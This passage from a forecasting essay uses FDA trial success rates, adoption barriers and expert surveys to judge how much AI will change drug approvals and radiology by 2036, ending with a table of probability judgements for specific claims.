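The structure of the trials suggests why. These are the FDA's approximate figures for drugs in general.

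| Phase | People | What it tests | Duration | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 | Safety and dose | several months | 70% |
| 2 | up to several hundred | Whether it seems to work | up to 2 years | 33% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 | Whether it beats the alternative | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

Using the middle of the last range, the chance of passing all three phases is:

0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275 ≈ 6.4%

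If better-designed molecules raised the first figure to 90% and changed nothing else, the chance would rise only to 8.2%. Phase 1 mainly tests whether people can tolerate the molecule, which careful design can improve. In phase 2, many drugs fail because the biological idea was wrong, for example because blocking a certain protein doesn't help patients. AI will greatly increase the number of new drugs only if it also gets better at choosing what to target.

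The one-drug forecast is much safer than a forecast about the success rate. If 50 AI-discovered drugs enter trials by 2030, and each has an independent 6.4% chance, the chance that at least one passes all three phases is:

1 − (1 − 0.064)^50 ≈ 96%

Zasocitinib's application raises this further. But one approval by 2036 would tell us almost nothing about whether AI had made drug development better.

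### Why medicine is slower and steadier

Trials are the longest delay. A drug that the FDA approves in 2036 will usually have to enter human trials by about 2030, to allow for the trials, the gaps between phases and about a year of review. Companies list most of these trials in public registers, so by 2030 a forecaster will be able to count most of the candidates for 2036, much as Epoch AI counts data centres under construction.

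Bilodeau cites an estimate that developing a drug can take up to 15 years. Suppose six of those years come before the first human trial, and AI cuts them to two. The total falls from 15 years to 11, or by 27%, even though AI has made the work before the trial three times as fast.

A September 2026 survey of 637 American and British scientists, *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), suggests that many have already run into this problem. On average, they said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only 25% said that it had shrunk. The researchers concluded that the bottleneck was moving to later stages, such as testing and checking. The scientists estimated their own time savings, and Google and Google DeepMind, which sell AI, helped run the study. The growing backlogs are more convincing than the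 hours saved because they are less flattering to the companies.

Hospitals also have to wait for a product to be authorised and for somebody to pay for it. The older breast-screening software shows that an insurer's decision to pay can spread a tool quickly, whether or not it helps. Liability is another obstacle, because if software reads a scan alone and misses a tumour, the hospital, the manufacturer and their insurers have to settle who is responsible. Having a doctor sign every report avoids that dispute but limits how much work the software can take over.

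These delays make adoption easier to forecast. Thousands of hospitals buy equipment on their own budgets and at different times, so no single new model can double adoption overnight. Once a hospital has connected a product to its records and trained its staff, it has good reason to keep it. By contrast, a single release can raise benchmark scores by 20 points in a day.

However, this steadiness depends on institutions that can change. The FDA makes all the American authorisations, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that turnover among its leaders has left the pace of its AI plans uncertain. Governments can also move much faster when they want to. The first volunteer received Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine in March 2020, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use that December. Anyone making a long-range forecast about drugs is therefore assuming that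 regulators won't treat AI's discoveries as an emergency.

### A tenth of new drug sales, or half

Experts disagree most about outcomes. LEAP asked its panel what share of sales of drugs newly approved in the United States would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. The median expert said 25%, and the median member of the public said 15%. A quarter of the experts said 50% or more, and another quarter said 10% or less.

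Some of this fivefold difference may come from the question's wording. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* counts a drug if its discoverers used AI methods that became available after 2022. Zasocitinib, the drug most likely to become the first approved "AI drug", wouldn't count, because Nimbus had already tested it in patients by the end of 2022. By the 2030s the definition may be too broad. If every drug company uses such methods somewhere in its research, a generous judge could put the share close to 100% even if patients were no better off.

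Sales are also a poor quantity to forecast because a few drugs earn much of the money. One best-selling weight-loss or cancer drug could move the share by ten points or more, and whether its chemists had used AI might be a matter of chance. The number of AI-discovered drugs that pass phase 2 would be easier to forecast and would be better evidence of whether AI helps.

### Claims about 2036, from safe to unsafe

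The probabilities below are judgements, conditional on the FDA continuing to require human trials and to publish its list of devices in roughly its present form.

| Claim about the end of 2036 | Does it hold up? |
|---|---|
| The FDA has approved at least one drug whose makers credit AI with discovering it | Yes, about 97% |
| The FDA's list contains between 3,000 and 10,000 AI-enabled devices | Yes, about 80% |
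| AI reads most common types of scan at least as accurately as a typical radiologist, including in hospitals it has never seen data from | Probably, about 80% |
| The United States has a third fewer radiologists than in 2026 | No |
| AI-discovered drugs bring in half of new drug sales | Nobody can say |
| AI has cured most diseases | No |

The third claim is less certain than it may look, because a program can score well on scans from the hospitals that supplied its training data and do worse on scans from another hospital's machines. Ten years should be long enough to fix this, but nobody has a long record of tests at other hospitals to extrapolate from.

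The claim that the number of radiologists will fall by a third by 2036 is implausible, mainly because the workforce can't shrink that fast unless hospitals dismiss radiologists they already employ. Even if every hospital stopped taking trainees in 2027, those already in training would keep qualifying until about 2032, and retirements over the next four years would remove far less than a third of the workforce. Hospitals might dismiss radiologists if AI took over the whole job, but nothing in the past ten years suggests that it will.

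Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of AlphaFold, raised $5 billion in 2026 and hopes to "one day solve all diseases". But Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, an optimistic review of the industry, is "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases within ten years. The time drug trials take supports this doubt. For most diseases to have an approved cure by 2036, nearly all the successful drugs would have to be in human trials by about 2030, and for many diseases nobody yet knows what such a drug should do.
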